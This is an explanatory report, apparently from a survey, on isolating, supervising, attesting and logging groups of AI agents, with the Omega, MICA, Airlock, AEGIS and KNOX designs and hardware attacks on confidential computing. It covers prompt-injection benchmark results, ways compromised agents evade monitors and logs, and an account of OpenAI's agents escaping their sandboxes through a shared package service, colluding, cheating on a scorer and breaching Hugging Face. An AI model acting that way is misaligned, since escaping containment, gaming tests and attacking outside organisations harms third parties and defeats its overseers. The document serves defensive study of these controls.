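The simplest way to protect a group is to give each agent its own confidential virtual machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) found this too slow and wasteful for agents that start on demand. Each virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start and needed memory for its own operating system. AMD's hardware also allows only about 500 confidential virtual machines on a server.

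The Omega system runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. It separates the agents from their supervisor with an AMD processor feature that divides the machine into privilege levels. Software at one level cannot access the memory of a more privileged level without permission.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the most privileged | A small trusted monitor | Records digests of the software as it starts, and sets which memory the other levels can use |
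| 1 | The platform and the orchestrator | Control the GPU, storage and network, start agents and check their requests |
| 2, the least privileged | The agents and the model service | Carry out the tasks and generate text |

The agents all share privilege level 2, so the privilege levels cannot separate them. The platform separates them by giving each agent its own area of memory. An agent can access the network and the disk only through the platform.

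The agents also share one model service, which runs a single copy of the model and can process requests from several agents together. The agents send it prompts and receive text, but they cannot read the model's weights, which may belong to another company.

The orchestrator acts as the supervisor. It checks each tool call and each message to another agent against rules written in a small policy language. For the payments agent, the employer could permit a call under this condition:

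functionIs("transfer") ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 5000) ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 1) ∧ userAllows("transfer")

The agent may then make a single transfer of at most $5,000, and only if the manager confirms it. Omega translates such rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, and runs the engine outside the agents' reach. Omega does not apply the rules to requests for text from the model, because a bad plan has no effect until an agent acts on it.

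### Attesting only what has changed

The employer may want evidence of which model, agent and rules produced an answer. Measuring all of them for every request would be slow. In the tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, or 25.5 seconds in total.

Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. The user verifies the platform and the GPU once and sets up an encrypted connection. Omega measures the model, the agent's code and the agent's built-in rules when it first loads them, and keeps the digests in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's rules and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The final report combines the stored digests with the new ones.

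The researchers modelled this protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance produced the result and the attacker learned neither the request nor the answer. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports are reliable.

The saved digests describe each component as Omega loaded it, so an agent's digest stays the same if an attacker later takes over the agent. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured once Omega has validated it, and they do not try to defend against later compromise.

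### What the security tests of Omega found

Bodea and colleagues adapted the MCPSecBench benchmark to test the policy rules. They placed malicious instructions in the agent's working text and gave the agent 20 user requests for each of five kinds of attack. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded over ten runs with the GPT OSS 120B model.

| Attack | Without rules | With rules |
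|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a legitimate action | 90% | 0% |
| Reading forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altering the user's task | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The last zero depends on the user checking the payment. In the example for that attack, a planted instruction adds 1,000 to a transfer, and the rule asks the user to confirm it. A user who confirms without reading the amount will send too much.

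The other zeros show that the engine enforces its rules, but the researchers wrote the attacks, the simulated tools and a suitable rule for each attack. An employer would have to write its rules before knowing the attack. The results also provide little evidence about the hardware, because the same engine on an ordinary server would have blocked the same calls.

Blocking an attack did not always mean the agent completed the user's task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests without malicious text, 71.2% with malicious text, and 81% with both malicious text and the rules switched on. For a much smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. The rules helped somewhat because the agent received an error message after each refusal and could try something else.

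Bodea and colleagues did not test Omega against attacks that they expected attestation to prevent, such as impersonating a tool server. Their paper does not show how easy this impersonation is without attestation, although Forough and colleagues report that the Omega tests showed this.

The most important gap is that the tested prototype lacked both the privilege levels and the trusted start-up. Nobody has therefore tested whether an agent at level 2 could break into the orchestrator at level 1, although the design depends on that boundary. The researchers separately measured how long switching between levels takes and estimated that the levels would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%.

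### How fast is Omega?

The researchers compared Omega with three other arrangements: one gave each agent its own container, another an ordinary virtual machine, and the third a confidential virtual machine. Each arrangement used one shared model. Only Omega and the confidential virtual machines used the GPU's confidential mode. The table's start-up times for containers and Omega were calculated from ratios in the paper.

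| Arrangement | Time to start an agent | Time until the model's first output |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | About 0.03 s | 20.38 ms |
| Ordinary virtual machines | About 6.5 s | 22.67 ms |
| Confidential virtual machines | About 18.1 s | 31.78 ms |
| Omega | About 0.1 s | 31.33 ms |

Omega started an agent about 180 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine did, because it does not have to start another operating system. It also used about a tenth of the memory when the agents were idle. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, one request in a hundred waited at least 38 seconds with separate confidential machines, while Omega's delays were close to those of containers.

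The advantage was smaller in realistic work. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, each step took 5–20% less time with Omega than with separate confidential machines, but an average of 7% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers. According to the paper's introduction, Omega matches the performance of systems without this protection. That is roughly true for virtual machines but not for containers.

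According to the introduction, agents inside the same confidential machine also exchange messages more than ten times faster than agents in separate ones. In the direct test, messages were three to seven times faster. The gain came from using shared memory instead of a web protocol.

### How MICA checks a group that shares no trust

Omega requires everyone whose agent runs in the machine to trust the same orchestrator. That is reasonable for the employer's own three agents, but harder to accept if one company supplies the records agent, another supplies the model, and neither will let the other inspect its code.

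MICA, presented in *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), gives each component its own confidential virtual machine and controls the channels between them. It addresses a gap in existing hardware, where a trusted execution environment protects a program's private memory but does not limit what the program writes to memory it shares with the host. Customers therefore have to trust all the code inside the environment not to leak their data. This is unrealistic for an agent that writes code as it works, because a digest taken at start-up cannot cover code the agent has not written yet.

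MICA applies Lampson's idea of confinement instead. Each component has a policy that lists its channels, who may read or write each one, and what channels its partners may have. A component that may communicate with the host is a gateway. MICA checks the policies in the firmware beneath the virtual machines:

1. A component starts normally but cannot yet use the group's protected channels.
2. It submits its policy. The firmware removes its access to any memory shared with the host that the policy does not list.
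3. The firmware follows each channel to the component's partners, then to their partners, and checks that all the policies agree.
4. If they agree, the firmware opens the channels. If they conflict, it shuts the new component down.
5. The component cannot change its policy afterwards.

Suppose the employer makes the supervisor the only gateway for the relocation agents. The records agent's policy allows it to send data to the payments agent and lists every channel the payments agent may have. If a developer later gives the payments agent a channel to the research agent, the records agent could again reach the research agent indirectly. With MICA, the two policies would conflict, and the firmware would shut down whichever agent tried to join second.

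This is the reachability check from the previous section, enforced by firmware. MICA produces one signed report for the whole group, which lists the digest and policy of every component and the channels in use. The employer can use this report to verify the check from outside before releasing the key to the personnel files.

The policies also cover data that a component could hide in the details when it hands control to the host, for example by making a request or causing an error. MICA can allow each kind of handover, block it, or remove the details first. It does not eliminate leaks through timing or shared parts of the processor.

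MICA controls which components can communicate, but it does not track individual pieces of data. The payments agent has to communicate with the supervisor, so it could also send it salary data. The employer still has to trust the supervisor, as the gateway, to check what leaves, but no longer has to trust the other components to keep the data confidential.

Al Sadi and colleagues built four working examples. In one, a filter sat between an agent and its model, and a small network component was the only gateway. The agent and the model could not bypass the filter because no other channel connected them. The examples show that the policies can describe useful arrangements, but the researchers did not test the examples by attacking them.

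MICA increased the trusted firmware's code by 7%. Virtual machines took 2–4% longer to start, and each policy took about 1.5 seconds to check. A group report took 246 milliseconds for two components and 598 for three, because the prototype's search becomes much slower as the group grows. Messages travelled 2.5 to 14.5 times faster with MICA than encrypted messages sent through the host's memory.

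These figures are approximate because processors with Arm CCA are not yet widely available. The researchers tested the functions in an emulator and measured speed on a development board. All the components must run on the same host. Abdollahi and colleagues use related techniques to keep Airlock's supervisor apart from its agent.

### What attestation cannot show

Attestation shows which software a machine loaded, but not whether that software is trustworthy. If somebody poisoned a model during training, the hardware will still produce a valid report for it.

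External tools stay outside the boundary, so once the payments agent sends an account number to the bank, the employer's hardware cannot protect it there. An outside tool could run in its own trusted execution environment, but a report from that tool would not show that its answers are true. Forough and colleagues describe AttestMCP, an extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets an agent authenticate a tool's messages and check which abilities the tool may claim. This helps against impostors, but an authenticated tool can still return a harmful instruction.

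The operator can also learn from encrypted traffic without decrypting it. It may see when agents communicate, how much they send and which outside services they contact. A connection to a moving company followed shortly by one to a bank could reveal that someone is relocating.

An operator could also restart a confidential virtual machine from an earlier copy, so that an agent resumes with a ceiling that HR has since lowered. Omega protects the agents' stored memory by tagging each entry with a counter that only increases, which reveals when the operator has supplied an old entry.

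The operator can always refuse to run the agents or give them too little computing time. Omega and MICA are not designed to prevent such denial of service. Omega is also not designed to prevent physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. Language models may be particularly exposed to side-channel attacks because they produce text in a regular sequence of steps, but Forough and colleagues found no systematic study of this risk in trusted execution environments.

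### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections, both with physical access to a server and with software alone. In October 2025, a team disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that exposed secrets in the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which rely on a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, but said software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

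AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel gave the same reason in *TEE.fail* (2025) for leaving its position unchanged.

A second physical attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that the processors can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. An attacker could make a confidential virtual machine continue with old data and, on Intel TDX, forge attestation reports, though the effect on AMD's system was more limited. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device cost less than $200, and the attacker needed brief physical access and control of the server's software. No simple software update can fix the weakness, and both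 companies again replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models.

That reply is consistent with what the companies promised, but it leaves a serious gap in the employer's protection. The hardware should guard against the operator, which has physical access to the servers. The employer must therefore still rely on the cloud company to control who enters the building and handles the machines.

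Attacks that need only software are more worrying, because an intruder could carry them out remotely after taking over the host. Several recent ones affected AMD SEV-SNP:

- **StackWarp.** A malicious host could run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released updates for most affected server processors in 2025.
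- **Fabricked.** A malicious host could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged the flaw and issued firmware updates.
- **Loss of a root secret.** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of one older generation of AMD server processors, called Milan.
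- **Mior.** XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another attack, published in September, that exposed protected memory and allowed forged reports.

The concentration on AMD may reflect where researchers looked, so it does not show that other companies' processors are safer. It still matters for Omega, which runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and assumes that the hardware works correctly.

Forged reports can do more damage than a leak from one machine, because the employer uses the reports to decide which machines receive its keys. The employer should at least refuse processors with known flaws that the maker has not fixed, and require current firmware for the rest. It should also give each agent only the keys it needs, so a forged report from the research agent's machine does not expose the personnel files.

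### Why is a chain of agents harder to attest?

Ordinary attestation involves two parties, one that supplies the evidence and one that checks it, but a chain of agents involves more. Suppose the employer's research agent asks a travel company's agent for a price, and that agent asks a third company's pricing service. The employer has checked its own agent, which has checked the travel company's agent, which has checked the pricing service.

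The employer cannot trust the pricing service just because the travel company has checked it. The travel company might have accepted outdated firmware or checked for different software. Its check might have been sound last week but not today. It also may have had no authority to vouch for others on the employer's behalf. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for combining attestations that accounts for all of this, including how far each agent's authority extends and whether somebody has revoked it.

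Omega and MICA avoid much of the problem by keeping the group on one machine. Omega's platform measures all the components inside it, and MICA's components share a host, so one firmware can see every channel. Neither can give the same evidence about an agent on another company's server, which may use different hardware and a different report format.

BlockA2A, another system in the survey by Forough and colleagues, combines attestation with a shared ledger. The hardware reports identify the code that each agent runs, and the ledger records what the agents did. This helps investigators trace a result across companies, but the employer still has to decide whose checks to accept.

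Even a complete set of reports would not show that the agents preserved the meaning of the original request. Each agent passes on part of the task in ordinary language, and the next may misread it or follow text that an attacker inserted. The approved software could run at every step and still produce a payment that the manager never intended. Requiring each agent to pass on no more authority than it received limits the damage, but it cannot confirm that the last agent understood the task.

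When the chain of agents is short and fixed, the employer can verify every machine itself and send each secret directly to the agent that needs it. This would work for the relocation claims because the employer knows all three agents in advance. It does not work when agents choose new partners during a task, because the employer may not know which machines to check until its data has reached them.

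## How can controls and records survive a compromised agent?

Attestation shows which software a machine loaded, but not whether an attacker took over that software afterwards. Suppose a web page leads the research agent to run a program that exploits a flaw in its operating system. The attacker then controls every process on that system, including the supervisor if it runs there. Whether the employer's rules and records survive therefore depends mainly on where the supervisor runs.

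### Three places for the supervisor

Abdollahi and colleagues compare three places to run the supervisor. It can run on the agent's host, separated from the agent by ordinary software such as a container. It can also share a confidential virtual machine with the agent, or have one of its own.

| Where the supervisor runs | What an attacker who controls the agent's operating system could read or change | What the machine's operator could read or change |
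|---|---|---|
| On the agent's host | The policy, credentials and log, if the agent and supervisor share a kernel. If the agent has its own virtual machine, the attacker must first break out of it | The policy, credentials and log |
| In the agent's confidential virtual machine | The policy, credentials and log | None of these, but the operator can stop the machine |
| In a separate confidential virtual machine | The agent's own programs, any files the policy lets it use, and the requests it sends | None of these, but the operator can stop either machine |

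The second arrangement keeps out the operator but does not protect against the agent. Omega's privilege levels are meant to add that protection but remain untested. The entries in the last column also depend on the hardware working as promised, which the attacks of 2025 and 2026 put in doubt.

An employer can separate the supervisor from the agent without special hardware. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service that runs on a different machine, so the agent's runtime holds neither keys nor policy. The employer must still trust whoever operates that second machine. NVIDIA promotes data processing units, networking devices with their own processors that can enforce rules without relying on the host's software. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could eventually run on such a device, provided that the agent cannot bypass it.

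### How Airlock handles a request

Airlock (Abdollahi et al., November 2026) implements the third arrangement with two confidential virtual machines. One runs the agent with its tools and sub-agents. The other, the Airlock machine, runs OpenShell's supervisor, holds the credentials and writes the log. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card, so the Airlock machine must handle all its file and network requests.

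When the payments agent contacts the bank, the request takes OpenShell's usual route from the broker, the small process beside the agent, to the supervisor. Airlock adds three protections along the way:

- The broker forwards the request through memory that only the two virtual machines share.
- After the supervisor approves the connection, the Airlock machine sends a record of it to an outside ledger. It waits for the ledger's receipt before opening the connection through its own network card.
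- The agent's request contains a fake credential. The supervisor replaces it with the real one, but only if the policy approves that use.

An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can bypass the broker and forge any request, but the supervisor treats every request as untrusted and checks it. The supervisor also starts all connections between the two machines and accepts none from the agent's machine, which gives the attacker fewer ways to reach the supervisor.

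Airlock controls file access similarly. Its machine holds the agent's entire file system and checks each request against a list of permitted paths. OpenShell already enforces the same list inside the sandbox with Landlock, but an attacker who controls the kernel could disable that check without affecting Airlock's. Airlock also refuses symbolic links that lead outside the agent's files.

The employer should give each agent in a group its own pair of machines. Each file request includes the name of the user account that made it, but the agent's own kernel supplies that name. If all three relocation agents ran in one virtual machine, an attacker who took over its kernel through the research agent could send requests in the records agent's name. Separate pairs use more memory, but they let the supervisor identify an agent by its connection.

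### What Airlock guarantees and leaves out

Airlock's trusted computing base includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, which runs a complete Linux kernel. Although Airlock adds only 629 lines to the firmware component that manages confidential virtual machines, the whole base is still far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson wanted. Its advantage over an ordinary host is that the agent can reach it only through two simulated devices, one for network connections and one for files.

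If those components work correctly, Abdollahi and colleagues claim four guarantees:

- **Policy:** file and network requests remain subject to the policy even after an attacker controls the agent's machine.
- **Credentials:** the agent's machine cannot directly read the credentials, and the supervisor uses them only for approved requests.
- **Channels:** the host cannot read or alter what passes between the two machines, or impersonate either of them.
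- **Records:** the agent cannot prevent or change log entries. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well, entries already in the outside ledger stay intact.

The guarantee for credentials does not hold if a service repeats the credential in its reply. A token that works only for the machine that requested it reduces this risk.

Airlock does not guarantee that an approved action is right. If the policy lets the payments agent contact the bank, an attacker can misuse the bank's permitted functions. Airlock also does not cover physical attacks or denial of service. An agent that colludes with the host could still signal through timing or the few hardware settings that the host must handle. The basic design does not stop the host from restoring an old copy of the disk, but Abdollahi and colleagues have built a prototype that adds this protection.

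### What Airlock costs

No commercial processor with the hardware Airlock needs was available when the researchers tested it, so they checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa development board, which imitates the protected machines in software. The results only approximate those on the target hardware, where the researchers expect lower overhead.

The table compares Airlock with an arrangement that keeps the agent and supervisor in one confidential virtual machine.

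| Measure | Same machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput, the rate of bulk transfer between agent and supervisor | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Throughput of small writes that must reach the disk at once | Baseline | 35% lower |
| Average time for a task, without the outside ledger | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
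| Average time for a task, with the outside ledger | Not tested | 95.0 s |

Other file operations lost at most 14%. Airlock's socket throughput is much lower, but at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second it is still faster than most internet connections, so the loss matters little to an agent that mostly waits for a model. Model calls took more than 70% of the time in both arrangements. Local work, which excludes model calls and remote tools, took 33% longer per task.

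The task times come from 12 benchmark tasks, each repeated six times. The agent took a different number of steps from run to run, so small differences between the averages may be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. Their baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the figures leave out the overhead of switching to one from an ordinary virtual machine. All these tests measure speed, while the case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design.

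### How an outside anchor exposes changes to a log

An attacker who has stolen data will want to remove the evidence. A hash chain makes this harder by linking every log entry to the one before it. If rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the function that calculates a digest and ‖ joins pieces of data, each entry stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

Suppose the log has 60 entries and entry 41 records a connection to a stranger's server. If the attacker deletes the server's name, the digest h₄₁ no longer matches the entry. Correcting h₄₁ breaks the link to entry 42, so the attacker must recalculate every later digest too. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can do this, and the false version will look consistent.

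To prevent this, the employer can use anchoring, which means regularly sending the latest digest to an outside service that adds entries but never changes them. If the service already holds h₆₀, the attacker's recalculated h₆₀ will differ from it, and anyone who compares the two will know that somebody altered the log. *aiAuthZ* explains that a complete rewrite is detectable only against such an anchor.

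The anchor is most useful when another organisation controls it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run by the same operator can expose tampering but still requires everyone to trust that operator. The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps, and internet companies use append-only logs on a large scale to record the certificates that identify websites.

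Airlock anchors its log in Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger. It groups log entries into short periods, calculates one digest for each period and sends it to the ledger with as many of the entries as fit in 8 kilobytes. If an attacker deletes the local copy, the entries that fit survive in the ledger, which also shows how many others there were. Airlock also links the log to its attestation report, so an investigator can confirm which software wrote the log.

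File entries reach the ledger every two seconds without delaying the agent. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its entry reaches the ledger, because nobody can recall data once it has left. The wait adds an average of 259 milliseconds per connection, or 3.8 seconds per task. If an attacker takes over the Airlock machine, the ledger may be missing the last few seconds of file access, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Log entries written after the takeover are unreliable, because the attacker controls the software that writes them.

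Airlock writes a log entry every ten seconds, even when an agent is idle. A longer gap therefore means that something has stopped the logging, and the employer can treat it as an alarm.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A hash chain protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal events that were never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The danger is greatest when an agent's own runtime keeps the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in which the runtime's hash chain detected none, while a log kept outside the runtime detected all of them.

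One authentic log entry and a full list of permissions are therefore enough to show that an agent broke a rule, but to show that it never broke one, the employer needs independent records that would have captured any violation.

Entries can also disappear by accident when several agents write to one log. Jing's system lost 9.66% of entries with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight, but none when actions ran one at a time. Locking the file during each write prevented the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, which would have hidden the gaps. A group's log needs a test with all the agents active, as well as a count of damaged or missing entries.

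Airlock's log is closer to complete because the agent has no other route to files or networks. It still falls short of the record of "all agent operations" claimed in the paper's abstract, because Airlock combines the reads and writes of an open file into one entry and does not record incoming traffic.

Even a complete log of requests may show that the records agent opened a personnel file and contacted its model, but not what it calculated in between or which facts it put in the encrypted message. The log also can't show intent, because a payment to the wrong account produces the same entry whether the agent misread a number, followed a planted instruction or deliberately acted against the employer. Investigators would need the conversation and the data's labels to distinguish these causes, and the agent's own explanation would not be reliable evidence.

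### Who may read the logs?

The more detail a log contains, the more sensitive it becomes. A log with full messages would put salaries, bank details and medical notes in one place, and an attacker might find it easier to steal than the original files. Even a file name or a connection to a clinic can reveal something private.

One remedy is to encrypt the contents and give out the key for each entry separately. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this by default. An investigator examining one relocation claim can then read only that claim's entries and still check that nobody altered the rest of the log.

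*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping sensitive records private and sending only their cryptographic commitments to the outside service. A commitment is a digest that fixes the content without revealing it. A plain digest of a salary would be a poor commitment, because an outsider could calculate the digest of every likely salary and look for a match. Combining the salary with a secret random number before calculating the digest prevents this. Airlock instead sends the entries themselves, so they survive the loss of the local log, but more information leaves the employer's machine.

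Privacy rules may require the employer to delete personal data after a set time, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may change. *aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by calculating the chain from digests of the contents. It can then erase the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping each entry's digest and recorded decision. The chain can still be verified, and the log records the erasure as a new entry.

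The agents should have no access to the log, because they could use it to communicate with each other. The employer could let security staff see times, destinations and decisions, and require a second person's approval before anyone reads the contents.

### Checking behaviour across agents on one machine

A problem that involves two agents can be hard to see in separate logs. If the records agent leaves a salary in a shared folder and the research agent sends it out, each log may look normal. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which compares activity across agents and is designed for research clusters, where many people's programs share machines and files.

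AEGIS gives each agent a profile of the files, destinations, tools and data volumes its task requires. A monitor in the kernel of each machine records when the agent opens files, connects to a network or starts a program. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which checks it against the profile. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, unless their profiles allow them to share data.

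The response depends on how serious the violation is. AEGIS can slow the agent, withdraw its access to shared files or suspend its job. For the most serious violations, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

In live tests on one machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting period. By then the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is little of a research dataset but enough for a salary and a date of birth, so AEGIS limits leaks but does not prevent them. The half second does not include the time needed to stop the job.

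In simulated tests, AEGIS missed the attack by two cooperating agents when the researchers turned off the comparison between agents. A monitor that examined each agent alone missed all four attacks. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions, too few to show how often it would interrupt ordinary work. The central verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time, but in worst-case tests the kernel monitor slowed file opening by 24% and reading by 28.3%.

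Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler remain trustworthy. An attacker who controls the agent's operating system could therefore send the verifier false reports. The employer could avoid this by making the same comparison with logs from several Airlock machines. Those logs would show which files and destinations each agent used, but not which programs it ran internally.

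### Enforcing a fixed sequence of steps

Checking each request separately can also miss an action that is allowed but comes at the wrong time, such as a payment before approval. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) enforces the order of actions. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities observe an AI system before its release.

A planning model reads the user's request before the agent sees any untrusted data, and writes an ordered list of tool calls. If eⱼ is the expected call at step j and α is the call that the agent proposes, KNOX allows it only if

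H(α) = H(eⱼ)

The digests match only if the tool and all its details are the same. KNOX also derives limits on system calls from the tools in the plan, and uses another model to judge whether a disclosure complies with privacy law. It records every decision in a graph, with a separate branch for each sub-agent. One signed hardware report covers the whole graph, so a regulator can detect a missing step or sub-agent.

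An exact sequence suits work whose details are known in advance, but it would be too strict for the relocation payment because the planner cannot know the amount until the research agent finds a price. The employer would need a rule that fixes the payee and the order of the steps but allows any amount up to the ceiling. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless changes of plan. They argue that a regulator can learn from how often this happens, but an employer would mainly want the work done.

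In tests on 400 short scenarios drawn from 40 sets of tools, KNOX blocked every departure from the planned sequence and allowed every expected call, as expected from an exact comparison. But the tools returned placeholder answers, so the tests do not measure how often a real task would need an unplanned step.

In the system-call tests, KNOX's monitor alone stopped 74 of 100 forbidden cases. It missed the other 26 because it could not detect calls made from inside a running tool, but operating-system restrictions stopped them. KNOX's judgements about privacy law were less reliable. It blocked all forbidden disclosures with two of the three agent models, but only 81.8% with the third. The added checks and records took less than 1% of the running time, not counting the overhead of confidential computing.

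KNOX keeps the agent and the monitor in one confidential virtual machine, and Duddu and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence only the outside data the agent reads. The design does not protect the monitor if the agent takes over the operating system. The hardware report also cannot directly confirm that the system-call limits were installed. Moving the monitor to a separate machine, as in Airlock, would protect the monitor's decisions about tool calls, but the system-call limits would still depend on the agent's kernel.

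### Stopping the whole group

When a check fails, stopping one agent may not be enough. KNOX's stop rule halts the affected sub-agent and lets the others finish, which is sensible after a timeout but dangerous if an attacker has reached the whole group. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, notes that stopping an agent may require action against each of its sub-agents. Its legal "kill switch" works by revoking the original authority, which invalidates every credential derived from it, whether or not the agents cooperate.

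For the relocation agents, the employer could carry out an emergency stop in this order:

1. **Close the exits.** The supervisor refuses all requests from the three agents and starts no new ones. With Airlock, this cuts off their files and networks even if an attacker controls their operating systems.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The employer cancels the group's access at the bank and every other service, in case a copy exists elsewhere.
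3. **Freeze the machines.** Investigators may need the contents of memory, which deletion would destroy.
4. **Deal with the payments.** The supervisor cancels those still in the outbox and lists those already sent, which only the bank may be able to stop.
5. **Secure the log.** The supervisor anchors the final entries before anyone restarts the group.

A frozen agent must not keep its old access when somebody restarts it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, OpenShell invalidates the old credentials and issues new ones when a sandbox restarts. If an administrator deletes a sandbox, the frozen agent loses its supervisor and cannot resume.

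The stop also has to reach every place where the agents run. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools. It also deactivated and encrypted an internal model involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every workload that used tools. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

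A complete stop is too broad when only one source of authority has become invalid. *VERA* (2026) requires a narrower revocation to name the exact delegation being withdrawn, reach agents at other companies, and spare agents that have another valid source of authority. Each service should also be able to check the revocation using signed evidence it already has.

When several revocations happen at once, the system must calculate their effect jointly. Suppose two managers have each authorised the payments agent to handle the same claim. The agent can continue if the employer withdraws one manager's authority, but must stop if the employer withdraws both. A system that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combined the results would wrongly let the agent continue.

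## How well have existing environments held?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that agents had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems, and the testers had switched off some safeguards to measure each model's full ability. The incidents are good evidence of how an environment performs under pressure, but weaker evidence about agents in ordinary products.

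### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and gave each one its own sandbox without direct internet access. It connected the sandboxes to a shared package service so that agents could install software, and that service could reach the internet.

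The package service was the boundary that failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used it as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

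The package service broke Lampson's rule of transitivity because it was neither trustworthy nor confined. Its software had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, and it had the internet access that the agents lacked. Until early July, many workloads also shared a credential for the service, so the credential could not be used to tell one agent from another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, reports that out of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did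 not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Impossible tasks added to the pressure. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents that found the board recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part, but this didn't protect Hugging Face because hundreds of others went ahead.

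The test ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, including filters for dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky tool calls. It also ran without chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But for its review, OpenAI improved the monitors using its knowledge of the incident, so they may perform less well on an unfamiliar incident.

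OpenAI also found that its production instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. With tens of thousands of agents running, however, some might still do so.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
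- **June 27.** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **July 4 to 7.** Heavy use by agents crashed the package service. Responders found that somebody had taken it over, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw. The tests then resumed.
- **July 8.** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
- **July 19 and 20.** An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents, and they connected the activity to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. By then agents also had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

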